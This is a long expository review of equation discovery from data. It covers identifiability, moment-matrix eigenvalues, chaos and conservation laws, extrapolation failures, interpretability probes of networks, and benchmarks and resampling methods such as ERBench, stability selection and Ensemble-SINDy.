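An example makes a poor benchmark if its data fit more than one equation. *Differentiation methods as a systematic uncertainty source in equation discovery* (2025) compared ways of computing derivatives by how well a program recovered the KdV coefficients from a single soliton. Even without noise, the average coefficient of uuₓ ranged from −0.03 to −1.91 depending on the method, against a reference value of 6. The method clearly mattered, but even exact derivatives would not have determined the coefficients if uₓ was among the candidate terms.

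The answer is harder to check with real waves. In *Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*, Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025) made solitons by pushing a piston by hand through water 32 millimetres deep, and filmed them from the side. They analysed all the videos together to reduce the risk of a poor equation. Two different methods found the same four terms: the three that theory predicts and a small fifth-derivative term. The resulting equations predicted unseen solitons with average errors of 6% and 4%, but their third-derivative coefficients were 0.62 and 0.52, compared with 0.17 in the standard theory.

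The agreement between methods makes it less likely that the equation is a quirk of one method. Heinrich and colleagues also take it as evidence that the equation is inherent in the data, but both methods used the same waves and looked for equations of the same general form, so any ambiguity in the data would affect both. The equation may differ from theory because the theory leaves out real effects, as Heinrich and colleagues suggest, or because these waves separate some candidate terms poorly.

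### Gravity or a spring

*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives an even simpler example, a planet on a circular orbit. In suitable units, gravity pulls a planet at distance r from the centre with a force of 1/r², and an ideal spring would pull it with a force of r. Both forces equal 1 at radius 1, so a planet that starts on that circle at the right speed stays on it and is in the same position at every moment under either law. At radius 2, the spring would pull eight times as hard as gravity.

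Real orbits are not perfect circles, so the two laws give slightly different forces. If the radius varies by 1% either way, the forces differ by at most about 3%. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by about 1.7% either way, so the forces differ by at most about 5%. The evidence against the wrong law grows with the square of this difference, so an orbit with half the variation requires about four times as many measurements to rule it out.

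A second planet at another distance would be far more informative, because under the spring law all planets would take the same time to complete an orbit.

### Sparse linear systems

Such coincidences seem rare in linear systems. A linear system has the form ẋ = Ax, where x lists n variables and A is an n × n table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of variable j on the rate of change of variable i. By a well-known theorem, if we draw all the entries at random from a continuous distribution, a single noise-free trajectory determines A with probability 1.

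Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, pointed out that such a matrix has no zero entries, so every variable affects every other. They instead set each entry to zero with probability p, independently, and drew the rest from a continuous distribution. They proved that no trajectory of the system can identify A with probability at least

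1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

Here pⁿ is the probability that a given column is entirely zero, so its variable affects nothing, including itself. The whole expression is the probability of at least two such columns. For five variables, this probability is about 0.9% when half the entries are zero on average, and about 53% when 80% are.

Two zero columns cause trouble because at least two independent combinations of the variables then never change. Suppose one combination stays at 2 and the other at 3. Then three times the first minus twice the second is always zero, so it can serve as H in any of the equations.

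Whether sparsity helps depends on the equation. In the simplest case, the two constant combinations are single variables, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. If the true law for a third variable is ẋ₃ = x₁, then ẋ₃ = ⅔x₂ is equally short and fits equally well. But if the true law is ẋ₃ = −x₃, adding H = 3x₁ − 2x₂, which is zero here, gives ẋ₃ = −x₃ + 3x₁ − 2x₂, and a preference for short equations would rule this out. Casolo and colleagues' bound covers both cases because they allow the rival to be any matrix, including a dense one. The probability that an equally sparse rival exists may be lower.

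They therefore also tested two practical estimators, SINDy and a neural ODE, on systems of 3 to 50 variables. A neural ODE is a neural network trained to reproduce trajectories, and they restricted theirs to linear equations and added a penalty to encourage sparsity. They kept only the estimates that closely reproduced the observed trajectory, and counted the entries that each estimate wrongly made zero or nonzero. For both methods, the share of wrong entries generally rose as the true systems became sparser. SINDy did better on very small, very sparse systems, probably because its cutoff deletes most coefficients anyway.

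This supports the theory only weakly. An estimator that always returned a matrix with no zeros would show the same rise, since its share of wrong entries would equal the share of true zeros.

Some real systems may be sparse enough for this to matter. Casolo and colleagues found several zero columns in a reference network of gene regulation in *E. coli*, although they warn that such networks are incomplete.

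A system can also be identifiable in principle but nearly unidentifiable from a particular trajectory. Suppose a variable stays at zero whenever it starts there. We cannot learn its effects from a trajectory that starts with it at zero, and we can learn little from one that starts very close to zero. Casolo and colleagues proved that two different systems can follow almost the same path for a long time from such a nearby start. In their experiments, estimates got worse as the starting point approached a region where a variable stays at zero. Longer recordings mostly improved the neural ODE's estimates, but not at the closest starting points.

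### The moment matrix

Gallo and colleagues measure how close an equation is to being unidentifiable by computing the moment matrix M, which engineers have long used. Each entry of M is the product of two candidate functions, averaged over the states that the system visits. If the coefficients of two equations differ by a vector d, the average squared difference between their predicted rates of change is dᵀMd. When M has a zero eigenvalue, some nonzero d makes this difference zero, and the combination of candidates with coefficients d is an H.

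For example, take the candidates 1, x² and y², and points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The moment matrix is

| | 1 | x² | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x² | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| y² | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Multiplying the columns by −1, 1 and 1 and adding them gives x² + y² − 1, which is zero in every row because every point lies on the circle. If the points instead fill the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, the average of (x² + y² − 1)² is 0.29 and the zero eigenvalue disappears. It also disappears if the points stay on the circle but the only candidates are x and y.

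The smallest eigenvalue of M corresponds to the change in coefficients that is hardest to detect. If it is small but positive, more data or less noise can compensate. If it is zero, more data from the same motion can't help, since M depends only on the library and how often the system visits each state. Researchers can estimate the eigenvalue before running a discovery program, without knowing the true equation. Like SINDy's cutoff, it depends on the units, so Gallo and colleagues also calculated a version with every candidate term scaled to the same size.

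### One system in eight regimes

Researchers had already compared discovery on different systems, some more chaotic than others. Such comparisons also change the equations, so they can't isolate the effect of the motion. Gallo and colleagues kept the equations fixed and changed only one constant, the forcing f, in Lorenz-84, a simple model of atmospheric circulation:

ẋ₀ = −x₁² − x₂² − ¼x₀ + ¼f

ẋ₁ = x₀x₁ − 4x₀x₂ − x₁ + 1

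ẋ₂ = 4x₀x₁ + x₀x₂ − x₂

Depending on f, the system eventually settles at a fixed point, repeats a loop or moves chaotically. Gallo and colleagues studied eight regimes: a fixed point (R0), a small loop (R1), a large loop (R2) and five chaotic regimes (R3 to R7), ordered by how fast nearby trajectories separate. They simulated five trajectories in each regime and discarded the early part of each trajectory, before the system reached its long-term behavior.

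SINDy chose from the 20 polynomial terms up to third degree, and PySR built formulas by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Gallo and colleagues scored the results on terms and coefficients, with 1 for a perfect equation. For example, the second equation would score 0.87 if it lacked its constant but was otherwise exact.

The table gives the programs' scores with plenty of noise-free data when Gallo and colleagues offered them first both true and false terms, then only the true terms.

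| Regime | Smallest eigenvalue | True and false terms on offer | Only true terms on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, fixed point | 0 | at most 0.25 for both | SINDy 0, PySR 0.49 |
| R1, small loop | 0.00006 | SINDy 0.64, PySR 0.89 | 1.0 for both |
| R2, large loop | 0.0016 | at least 0.98 for both | at least 0.98 for both |
| R3–R7, chaos | 0.0017 to 0.0050 | at least 0.98 for both | at least 0.98 for both |

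The programs failed at the fixed point because false equations fit the data there as well as the true one. For example, suppose a falling ball obeys v̇ = −9.8 − 0.5v, and every measurement is taken at its terminal velocity, v = −19.6, where the acceleration is zero. Halving both coefficients gives v̇ = −4.9 − 0.25v, which fits just as well. So does v̇ = 0, which has no terms. Gallo and colleagues proved that for every equation with at least one term, a different equation fits fixed-point data equally well and is at least as short.

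On the small loop, SINDy recovered the equations perfectly from about 30 noise-free samples, using settings chosen with knowledge of the true coefficients. But when Gallo and colleagues added 2% noise, the score fell to 0.60 even with 5,000 samples, and at 5% noise it was 0.28. When an eigenvalue is close to zero, different equations fit the data so similarly that a small amount of noise can hide the difference.

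In another test, SINDy's library contained eight cubic terms, none of which appears in the true equations. On two of the five small-loop trajectories, SINDy found equations that contained no true terms but still reached an R² (the share of variance explained by the predictions) of 1.00 on held-out data. The held-out data came from a later stretch of the same trajectory, where the loop repeats the same states. The test therefore checked whether the equations worked on that loop and gives little evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

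Chaotic data did not consistently produce better scores than the large loop. With 10% noise and simple derivative estimates, SINDy scored 0.55 on the least chaotic regime and 0.44 on the most chaotic, compared with 0.30 on the large loop. But with 20% noise, PySR scored 0.25 on the most chaotic regime, compared with about 0.47 on the large loop.

Gallo and colleagues then repeated the study on Lorenz-96, a system with five variables and 56 candidate terms. The smallest eigenvalue was zero for both repeating loops, so a loop that is varied enough for one system and library may not be for another. The early motion they had discarded can also help identify the equations. In a separate example, where the system settles onto a circle, they replaced half of 600 samples with samples from before it settled. The zero eigenvalues disappeared, and both programs recovered the equations exactly.

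All of these systems were simulated, and all their variables were measured. Gallo and colleagues have not tested how well the smallest eigenvalue alone predicts whether discovery will succeed.

### Does discovery require chaos?

The success on the large loop seems to contradict *When Is a System Discoverable from Data? Discovery requires chaos* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025). The paper's argument rests on Scholl and colleagues' result that, if the law may be any continuous function, a single trajectory identifies it only by coming arbitrarily close to every point of the region in question. A trajectory that settles on a loop leaves gaps where the law could be different. Chaotic motion mixes, so one trajectory can cover the whole region.

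Shumaylov and colleagues also considered analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a thin set, such as a surface in three dimensions. If a trajectory fills out something thicker than a surface, no nonzero analytic H can be zero all along it. The attractor of the classic Lorenz system, the set on which its trajectories settle, has a fractal dimension of about 2.06, just above the 2 of a surface. They used this to prove that a single trajectory identifies the system among all analytic ones.

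Conservation laws have the opposite effect. If a quantity such as energy keeps the value k along a trajectory, then energy − k is zero there and is therefore an H. A second trajectory with another energy k′ doesn't help in this class, because the product (energy − k)(energy − k′) is zero on both. An analytic system with such a conserved quantity is therefore unidentifiable from any finite number of trajectories. With a limited library, however, the product soon requires terms that the library doesn't contain, which is why a second soliton was enough for Rudy and colleagues.

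Whether chaos is necessary therefore depends on the class of equations assumed. An oscillator that obeys ẋ = −y and ẏ = x can move round a circle of radius 1.

| Assumed class | Does the circle identify the law? | A rival for ẋ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations in x and y | Yes | None |
| Polynomials up to third degree | No | −y + x(x² + y² − 1) |
| All continuous functions | No | −y on the circle, anything continuous elsewhere |

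The motion isn't chaotic, but with a strong enough assumption the data can still identify the equation. Gallo and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The large loop was varied enough to identify the equation from 20 candidate terms, and the small loop was enough when the candidates were limited to the true terms.

Shumaylov and colleagues accept much of this. They write that chaos "is not technically necessary in all function classes", and that methods with finite or sparse search spaces can succeed without it. They also give an analytic counterexample, in which a non-chaotic trajectory that spirals into a point identifies its system. Their subtitle is therefore stronger than what they prove. In their experiments on Lorenz-96, predictions outside the training region became accurate at the onset of chaos, but Gallo and colleagues object that prediction error doesn't show whether a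 method found the right terms.

Narrowing the class of candidate equations can exclude the true law. The library of eight false cubic terms was a very narrow class, and even a unique best equation from it would have been wrong. A claim that the data identify an equation is therefore only as good as the reasons for believing that the class contains the true one. Those reasons must come from outside the data, for example from known physics.

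Shumaylov and colleagues' argument is most relevant to engineering, where designers avoid chaos. A machine that runs steadily visits few states, so a recording of its normal operation, however long, may fit many equations. To choose between them, an engineer must already know something about the machine's physics, or disturb the machine and record how it responds.

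## Why do accurate equations fail outside the data they were fitted to?

Engineers often have to predict how a machine will behave in conditions for which they have no data. An equation that closely fits the recorded data can fail in new conditions for three reasons. It may contain the wrong terms. It may have the right terms but slightly wrong constants, whose effect grows. Or the system may enter a regime where another law holds.

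### Wrong terms, inexact constants and new regimes

Suppose the true law is y = sin x, and all the data lie between x = −1 and x = 1. One program returns x − x³/6, the start of the Taylor series for sin x, and another returns sin(1.01x).

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | sin(1.01x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| 5 | −0.959 | −15.833 | −0.944 |
| 300 | −1.000 | −4,499,700 | 0.987 |

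Within the range of the data, the polynomial fits better than sin(1.01x). It explains 99.998% of the variation, and its mean squared error is about a third as large. But at x = 5 it is wrong by almost 15. A closer fit does not correct this error. Adding the next Taylor term, x⁵/120, improves the fit near zero but changes the prediction at x = 5 to 10.2. Wrong terms are also why the golf-ball forecast fell towards minus infinity, and why a spring law fitted to a circular orbit would fail.

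The formula sin(1.01x) is still close to sin(x) at x = 5, but the two waves drift out of step, and by x = 300 they have nearly opposite values. More data does help here, because halving the error in the constant doubles the distance over which the formula is useful. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so halving the initial error extends the forecast only by the time an error takes to double.

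An accurate equation can fail when the system enters a new regime. Suppose a kettle puts 1,000 watts into a kilogram of water at 20 °C. Ignoring heat losses, the temperature in °C after t seconds is 20 + 0.239t. This formula correctly gives 92 °C at 300 seconds. At 600 seconds it gives 163 °C, but the water is at 100 °C because it began to boil after about 335 seconds. The formula had the right terms and constants for liquid water, and no analysis of the earlier readings could have revealed the boiling point. One could also say that the complete law has a term for boiling, which the early data did not reveal, so the distinction between a wrong term and a new regime is partly a matter of definition.

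Most benchmarks apply one simulated law everywhere. They can therefore reveal wrong terms and inexact constants, but say little about new regimes.

### Recovering a formula or only fitting it

Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, compared programs that search for a formula with programs that have learned to guess one. The latter use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It is trained in advance on many invented formulas and points sampled from them, so it can produce a formula for new data without a long search.

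The test used 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, with 255 data points for each. Voigt and colleagues drew the data either from the numerical range used in the transformers' pre-training or from elsewhere, and tested each resulting formula both within the range of its data and outside it. In each cell of the table, the first number is for data from the pre-training range and the second is for data from elsewhere.

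| Program | True formula recovered | R² within the data's range | R² outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR (search) | 45% / 40% | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Operon (search) | 23% / 17% | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
| NeSymReS (transformer) | 31% / 4% | 0.39 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.07 |
| E2E (transformer) | 0% / 0% | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.37 |
| TPSR (E2E plus search) | 35% / 6% | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.24 |

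Search did better overall, but accuracy outside the range seems to depend on whether a program recovers the true formula. NeSymReS was almost as accurate outside the range as within it when its data came from a familiar region, because it often found the true formula. (Its averages are low partly because it handles at most three variables.) PySR also failed when it found the wrong formula. Assuming its recovered formulas all score 1, its other formulas averaged about 0.65 within the range and 0.37 outside when the data came from other regions, much like E2E's.

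E2E's formulas show how this happens. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is F = qE. From one data set, E2E returned

F = 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³

This gives 1.014 instead of 1 when q and E are both 1, 123 instead of 100 when both are 10, and 212,100 instead of 10,000 when both are 100.

Voigt and colleagues also took the formula that E2E had produced for one two-variable problem, kept its form, and refitted its 12 constants to the other two-variable problems in a set of 14. The average R² was 0.989, compared with 0.981 for a quadratic with six constants. When a form can fit nearly any law in the set, a good fit is very little evidence of which law produced the data.

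The transformers in this study date from 2021 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Choosing a formula that extrapolates

A search returns a whole trade-off curve of formulas, so it may find one that extrapolates well and then not select it. Fall (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, gives an example. The true law was

y = −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x²

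and PySR received 50 noisy points with x between −2 and 2. No polynomial survived on the curve. The selected formula was exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808, which had an R² of 0.82 on the training range and −43 between 3 and 5. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. A longer formula on the curve, sin(0.167x + 0.608)(x − 3.148), scored 0.98 and 0.48.

At x = 5, the true value is 2.9. The longer formula gives 1.8, which is much closer than the exponential's 15.5. But the longer formula also has the wrong terms, so it fails at larger x. At x = 20 it gives −12, while the true value is 66.

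Fall's method fits a parabola to the ten data points nearest each end of the range to estimate the slope and curvature there. It then rejects formulas whose slope and curvature differ too much from these estimates, and picks a simple formula from the rest.

The main test used five seeds for each of 20 one-variable laws, or 100 runs. The test range was next to the training range and equally wide. R² exceeded 0.5 in 34% of runs with the new method, compared with 14% with PySR's selection.

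This is a real improvement over that baseline, but the evidence for the method has limits. Fall built the benchmark to include curves with both good and bad extrapolators among the candidate formulas. An older criterion, which chooses the formula with the shortest combined description of itself and its errors on the data, reached 35%. On 20 laws from a standard benchmark, the new method and PySR's selection both scored 60%, although such mixed curves were more common there. The method often could not separate the candidates because they had similar slopes and curvatures at the edges of the data.

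The baseline also looks odd, because the exponential's error in the example was seven times that of the longer formula, and PySR's default limit of 1.5 times the lowest error would have excluded the exponential. If the other runs selected formulas the same way, 14% may understate what PySR normally achieves.

### Disagreement as a warning

One can keep several formulas instead of choosing one, and see where their predictions differ. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, did this for 109 simulated problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. A language model proposed formulas, and the program fitted their constants and kept up to 24 of the best.

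The version with the best warnings had a median squared error of only 0.00000002 of the data's variance within the training range and 0.00006 beyond it. Yet its top formula matched the true function on only 12 of the 104 problems where Cham and colleagues could check. A standard statistical score, which rewards fit and penalises extra constants, typically gave nearly all the weight to a single formula, even though that formula could be wrong.

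A common way to put a margin of error on a prediction is to choose one wide enough to cover 90% of the errors on held-out data. This worked within the training range, but beyond it the margins came close to the target (at least 88% coverage) on only 58 of the 109 problems. When Cham and colleagues widened the margins wherever the retained formulas disagreed, without changing the predictions, that number rose to 100. The same adjustment raised the count from 28 to 68 for a version of SINDy that fits many equations to resampled data.

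Disagreement between the retained formulas is useful because checking for it requires no measurements from the new conditions, but it works only if the formulas differ in a relevant way. On one problem, the top five formulas were the same function written in five ways, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Formulas fitted to liquid water may also all wrongly predict 163 °C even after the water starts to boil.

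Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) argue in *Complex Equation Learner* that low error outside the training range is a practical proxy for whether a discovery program has found the true formula, since algebraic comparison is unreliable. Large errors there are good evidence that something is wrong, but small errors are weaker evidence that the formula is right, because a wrong formula can be accurate in one test range and fail in the next. Cham and colleagues found small errors beyond the training range far more often than they found the true function.

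### Formulas that imitate a network

Researchers also use symbolic regression to describe what a neural network computes. They can then test a formula on any input, because they can run the network to get the correct output.

In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) trained networks on snapshots of an 8 × 8 grid of atoms, each in one of two states. Their design forces a network to summarise each snapshot in a few numbers with a known physical meaning, such as how often neighbouring atoms match. One network estimated the strength of the laser field driving the atoms, and PySR searched for a formula to calculate that estimate from the summary numbers.

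Cybiński and colleagues tested the formulas on three kinds of artificial snapshot: disordered, mostly aligned, and alternating in a chessboard pattern. The table gives R² for three formulas from the trade-off curve, measured against the network's output.

| Formula | Real snapshots | Disordered | Aligned | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.82 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −0.62 |
| Middle | 0.91 | −7.1 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
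| Longest | 0.92 | −6.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

None of the equations was simple, accurate and robust at once. It may be that no short formula can express what the network computes, in which case no small set of terms is correct.

Another network sorted snapshots into two classes using only the average state of the atoms. Formulas for its full output varied in how well they extrapolated, and the one with an R² of 0.99 on real snapshots did worse on aligned ones than a formula with an R² of 0.50. A simple formula for only the boundary between the classes worked better, matching the network's classification on every artificial snapshot. It describes much less of the network's behavior than a formula for its output at every point.

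### A transformer that predicts orbits

Kepler described the orbits of the planets, and Newton explained them with a law of gravitation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used symbolic regression to test whether a network trained only to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million solar systems simulated under Newton's law. Each system had one to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

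Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network would learn from a small amount of new data. They made 100 small data sets, each with a quantity to predict that was a simple function of the system's state (its masses, relative positions and velocities), and trained a separate copy of the network on each. A network that relied on the state should give similar predictions for similar states, but the copies often didn't. They also often gave similar predictions for very different states.

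Next they trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points. The oracle predicted the forces well.

Finally, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They drew five random samples of its predictions and ran PySR on each, with the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as variables. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

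| Sample | Formula that PySR found for the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

PySR found the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample instead of one universal law.

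The network's poor force predictions in our solar system are the clearest evidence about it. The team had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which cancels the masses. The correct answer then depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which is in the network's input. Even so, learning to predict orbits had not prepared the network to learn the inverse-square rule from a few examples. The test measures what the network learns easily, so its activations may still contain the necessary information.

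Results from the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn what is required to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained move-predicting networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. What the networks had learned still helped with other tasks. A transformer pre-trained on moves could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pre-training.

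The comparison with the oracle is less fair for the strength of the force. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbit alone can't determine the force. The oracle received the masses directly, while the network had to work from two labelled forces per test system. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by pre-training another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. PySR's formula for that network was m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

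The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance, and their values vary by at most a factor of about 1.9. The true forces in systems simulated this way can differ by a factor of around two billion, so these three formulas are nearly constant by comparison. Vafa and colleagues don't report how closely they match the network's predictions. PySR always returns a formula, so a strange one may only mean that no short formula fits.

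The oracle shows that PySR can find the law of gravity in nearly correct predictions, but not what PySR does with predictions as inaccurate as the network's. A better control would add errors of that size to the true forces and run the same search. If that search also returned five strange formulas, the differences between the network's five "laws" would be weak evidence of how the network makes its predictions.

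## What tests did equation discovery develop, and how well do they work?

### Recovering a planted equation

The most direct test of a discovery program is to simulate data from a known equation and check whether the program returns the same equation. PySR's search for the law of gravity in the oracle's predictions was a test of this kind.

The check has to compare terms, because a formula with the wrong terms can have a very small error. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, so slight noise would hide it even in data from far outside the training range.

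ERBench is a benchmark of 1,000 secret formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues hand out only data points and reorder the variables for every request. An earlier benchmark, SRBench, published its formulas, so developers could tune their programs to them. Its latest version ranks programs by predictive accuracy. LLM-SRBench uses new and altered equations so that language models can't recite them from memory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five programs on ERBench with default settings, along with plain linear regression.

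| Program | Formulas recovered | Average overlap with the true formula |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 |

The overlap is the number of subexpressions the two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. If the truth is (x + y)z and the program returns (x + y) + z, the formulas share four of six distinct subexpressions (x, y, z and x + y), so the overlap is 0.67.

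PySR's average score of 0.49 for parts shared with the true formulas includes the formulas it recovered, so it doesn't support Kahlmeyer and colleagues' conclusion that PySR's incorrect formulas still share half their parts with the true ones. If the recovered formulas all score 1, the incorrect ones average about 0.28, barely more than linear regression.

Recovery also depends heavily on which formulas a benchmark contains. On a set of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. On 40 formulas from the same set, its recovery rate was at least 96% even with five samples per variable. None of the five programs uses a large language model, so the results don't cover newer searches that do.

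The benchmark is lenient in counting a formula as recovered if it differs from the truth only by a constant offset or factor. By this rule, −0.5v is a recovery of −9.8 − 0.5v, although it leaves out gravity.

Researchers can also plant inputs that have no effect. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used data on vitamin B2 production and the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and the vitamin. With the penalty that predicted best on held-out samples, the lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

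A planted test shows how often a method goes wrong, but researchers need other tests to check whether its answer to a new problem is right.

### Refitting on resampled data

If a term is in the equation only because of noise in a few readings, a fit to different readings should usually omit it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used this idea in a procedure called stability selection. They draw half the samples at random, run the lasso or another selection method, and note which variables it picks. After many repetitions, they keep the variables it picked in at least a fraction π of the runs. On the gene data, the first four genes selected this way were all unshuffled.

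They also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidates and q is the average number the method picks per run. With 100 candidates, 5 picked on average and a 90% cutoff, the limit is 25/(0.8 × 100), or about 0.3. With a 60% cutoff, it is 1.25.

The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that the method does no worse than random guessing, and that the false candidates are interchangeable, so none is more likely to be picked than another. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but reports that the limit was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso.

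Equation discovery badly violates these assumptions. Successive readings of a moving system are not independent, and some false candidates closely resemble true ones. Suppose the method picks four true terms and one false term in every run, because the false term fits better than the true term it replaces. Every analysis then contains one false selection, about three times the limit. The gene experiment did not test this, because shuffling also removed the correlations between the false genes and the six real ones.

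Later versions of the theory avoid the assumption by guaranteeing something different. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) limits the number of selected variables that the underlying method rarely picks, whether or not they are false. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that this is practically the same as limiting false selections, because a variable that is picked often due to its strong correlation with the true ones is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, but equation discovery has to separate the true variables from those that only correlate with them. For a falling ball, height is strongly correlated with v², but only v² belongs in the law of drag.

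Randomising the method as well as the data can help with look-alikes. In Zhao and Yu's example, giving the false variable x₃ a small coefficient t adds t to the lasso's total penalty and removes 4t/3 from the penalty on x₁ and x₂, so the lasso includes x₃ in every large sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso gives each variable its own random penalty in each run. Suppose each penalty is either normal or triple, with equal probability. If the penalty on x₃ is triple and at least one of the others is normal, including x₃ adds 3t to the total and removes at most 8t/3, so the lasso omits it. This happens in three of the eight equally likely cases, so x₃ appears in only five-eighths of the runs and a 90% cutoff removes it. The true variables x₁ and x₂ appear in every run as long as the penalties are small. On the gene data, this version ranked all six real genes ahead of every shuffled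 one.

Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-SINDy*, applied resampling to sparse identification. They draw as many rows from the data as there are, with replacement, so each new data set contains about 63% of the original rows, some of them repeated. They fit an equation to each data set and call the share of equations that include a term its inclusion probability. The final equation uses the mean or median coefficients and leaves out terms with a low inclusion probability. In simulations, *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) found that this kind of selection was stable as the noise and the number of true terms varied.

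Fasel and colleagues report that their method found partial differential equations in data with more than twice as much noise as earlier researchers had managed. It also found the predator–prey equations in the hare and lynx records from 1900 to 1920. But this is the version of the data popular in teaching, and Klishin and colleagues also found the expected equations in it, though not in longer versions.

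### Why a wrong equation can win every time

Resampling measures how much a result depends on which readings are in the data, so it can't detect another equation that fits all the readings equally well. On a single soliton, the KdV equation and the one-way wave equation both fit every resample perfectly, and a sparse method picks the wave equation each time because it is shorter. The wave equation's false term then has an inclusion probability of 100%, and the two true terms of the KdV equation have 0%.

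The same is true of any error that all the readings share. Klishin and colleagues found that the method they used to estimate derivatives slightly shifted the coefficients for the Lorenz system. As the recording got longer, the margins of error shrank around the shifted values until they excluded the true ones.

Väärämäki (2026), in *Identification of partial differential equation description of nonlinear system from noisy data*, tested an ensemble of 1,000 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists first used to describe flame fronts:

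uₜ = −uuₓ − uₓₓ − uₓₓₓₓ

In a small enough domain, the true equation's solutions settle into a steady travelling wave, which also satisfies a one-way wave equation. The ensemble recovered the true equation when the noise was 0.001% of the signal, but returned the one-way wave equation at 0.01%.

It may have succeeded at the lower noise level because the wave had not completely settled. In a slightly smaller domain, a single noise-free fit found the true equation when the recording included the settling period, but found the one-way wave equation when it did not.

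Väärämäki's ensemble also left out a random fifth of the candidates in each first-stage fit. In the runs without uₓ, the three true terms could fit the wave about as well as uₓ did in the others, which would be a clear sign of ambiguity. But uₓ is missing from only a fifth of the runs, and the procedure discards any term that appears in fewer than half of them. A researcher would have to compare the errors of the runs with and without uₓ to see the ambiguity.

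### Requiring the same terms in separate experiments

New experiments can reveal an ambiguity because they can include states that the earlier data did not. Keeping or deleting each term in all the data sets at once removed the false height terms from the ball-drop equations but not the doubtful velocity term. All the balls fell from the same height, so their data sets could be misleading in the same way.

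Comparing equations from different experiments can give opposite results depending on whether their coefficients must match. The one-way wave equations for solitons of speeds 5 and 1 have the same single term but different coefficients, so they pass a test that compares only terms and fail one that also compares coefficients. The KdV equation passes both tests.

Each ball should have its own drag coefficient, but gravity should be equally strong for all of them. De Silva and colleagues let both vary from ball to ball, and a stricter test would have required the same value of gravity for every ball. But deciding which coefficients must match requires some knowledge of the physics.

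### Checking whether the data separate the candidates

Researchers can look for an ambiguity before fitting a model, for example by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the moment matrix. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) presents a related check that allows for noise.

One test for linear equations uses a table whose columns hold the values of the candidate terms. It divides the table's smallest singular value by its largest. The ratio is zero if one column is a linear combination of the others. For example, if u = eˣ⁺ᵗ, then u and uₓ are identical, so uₜ = u and uₜ = uₓ both fit and the ratio is zero.

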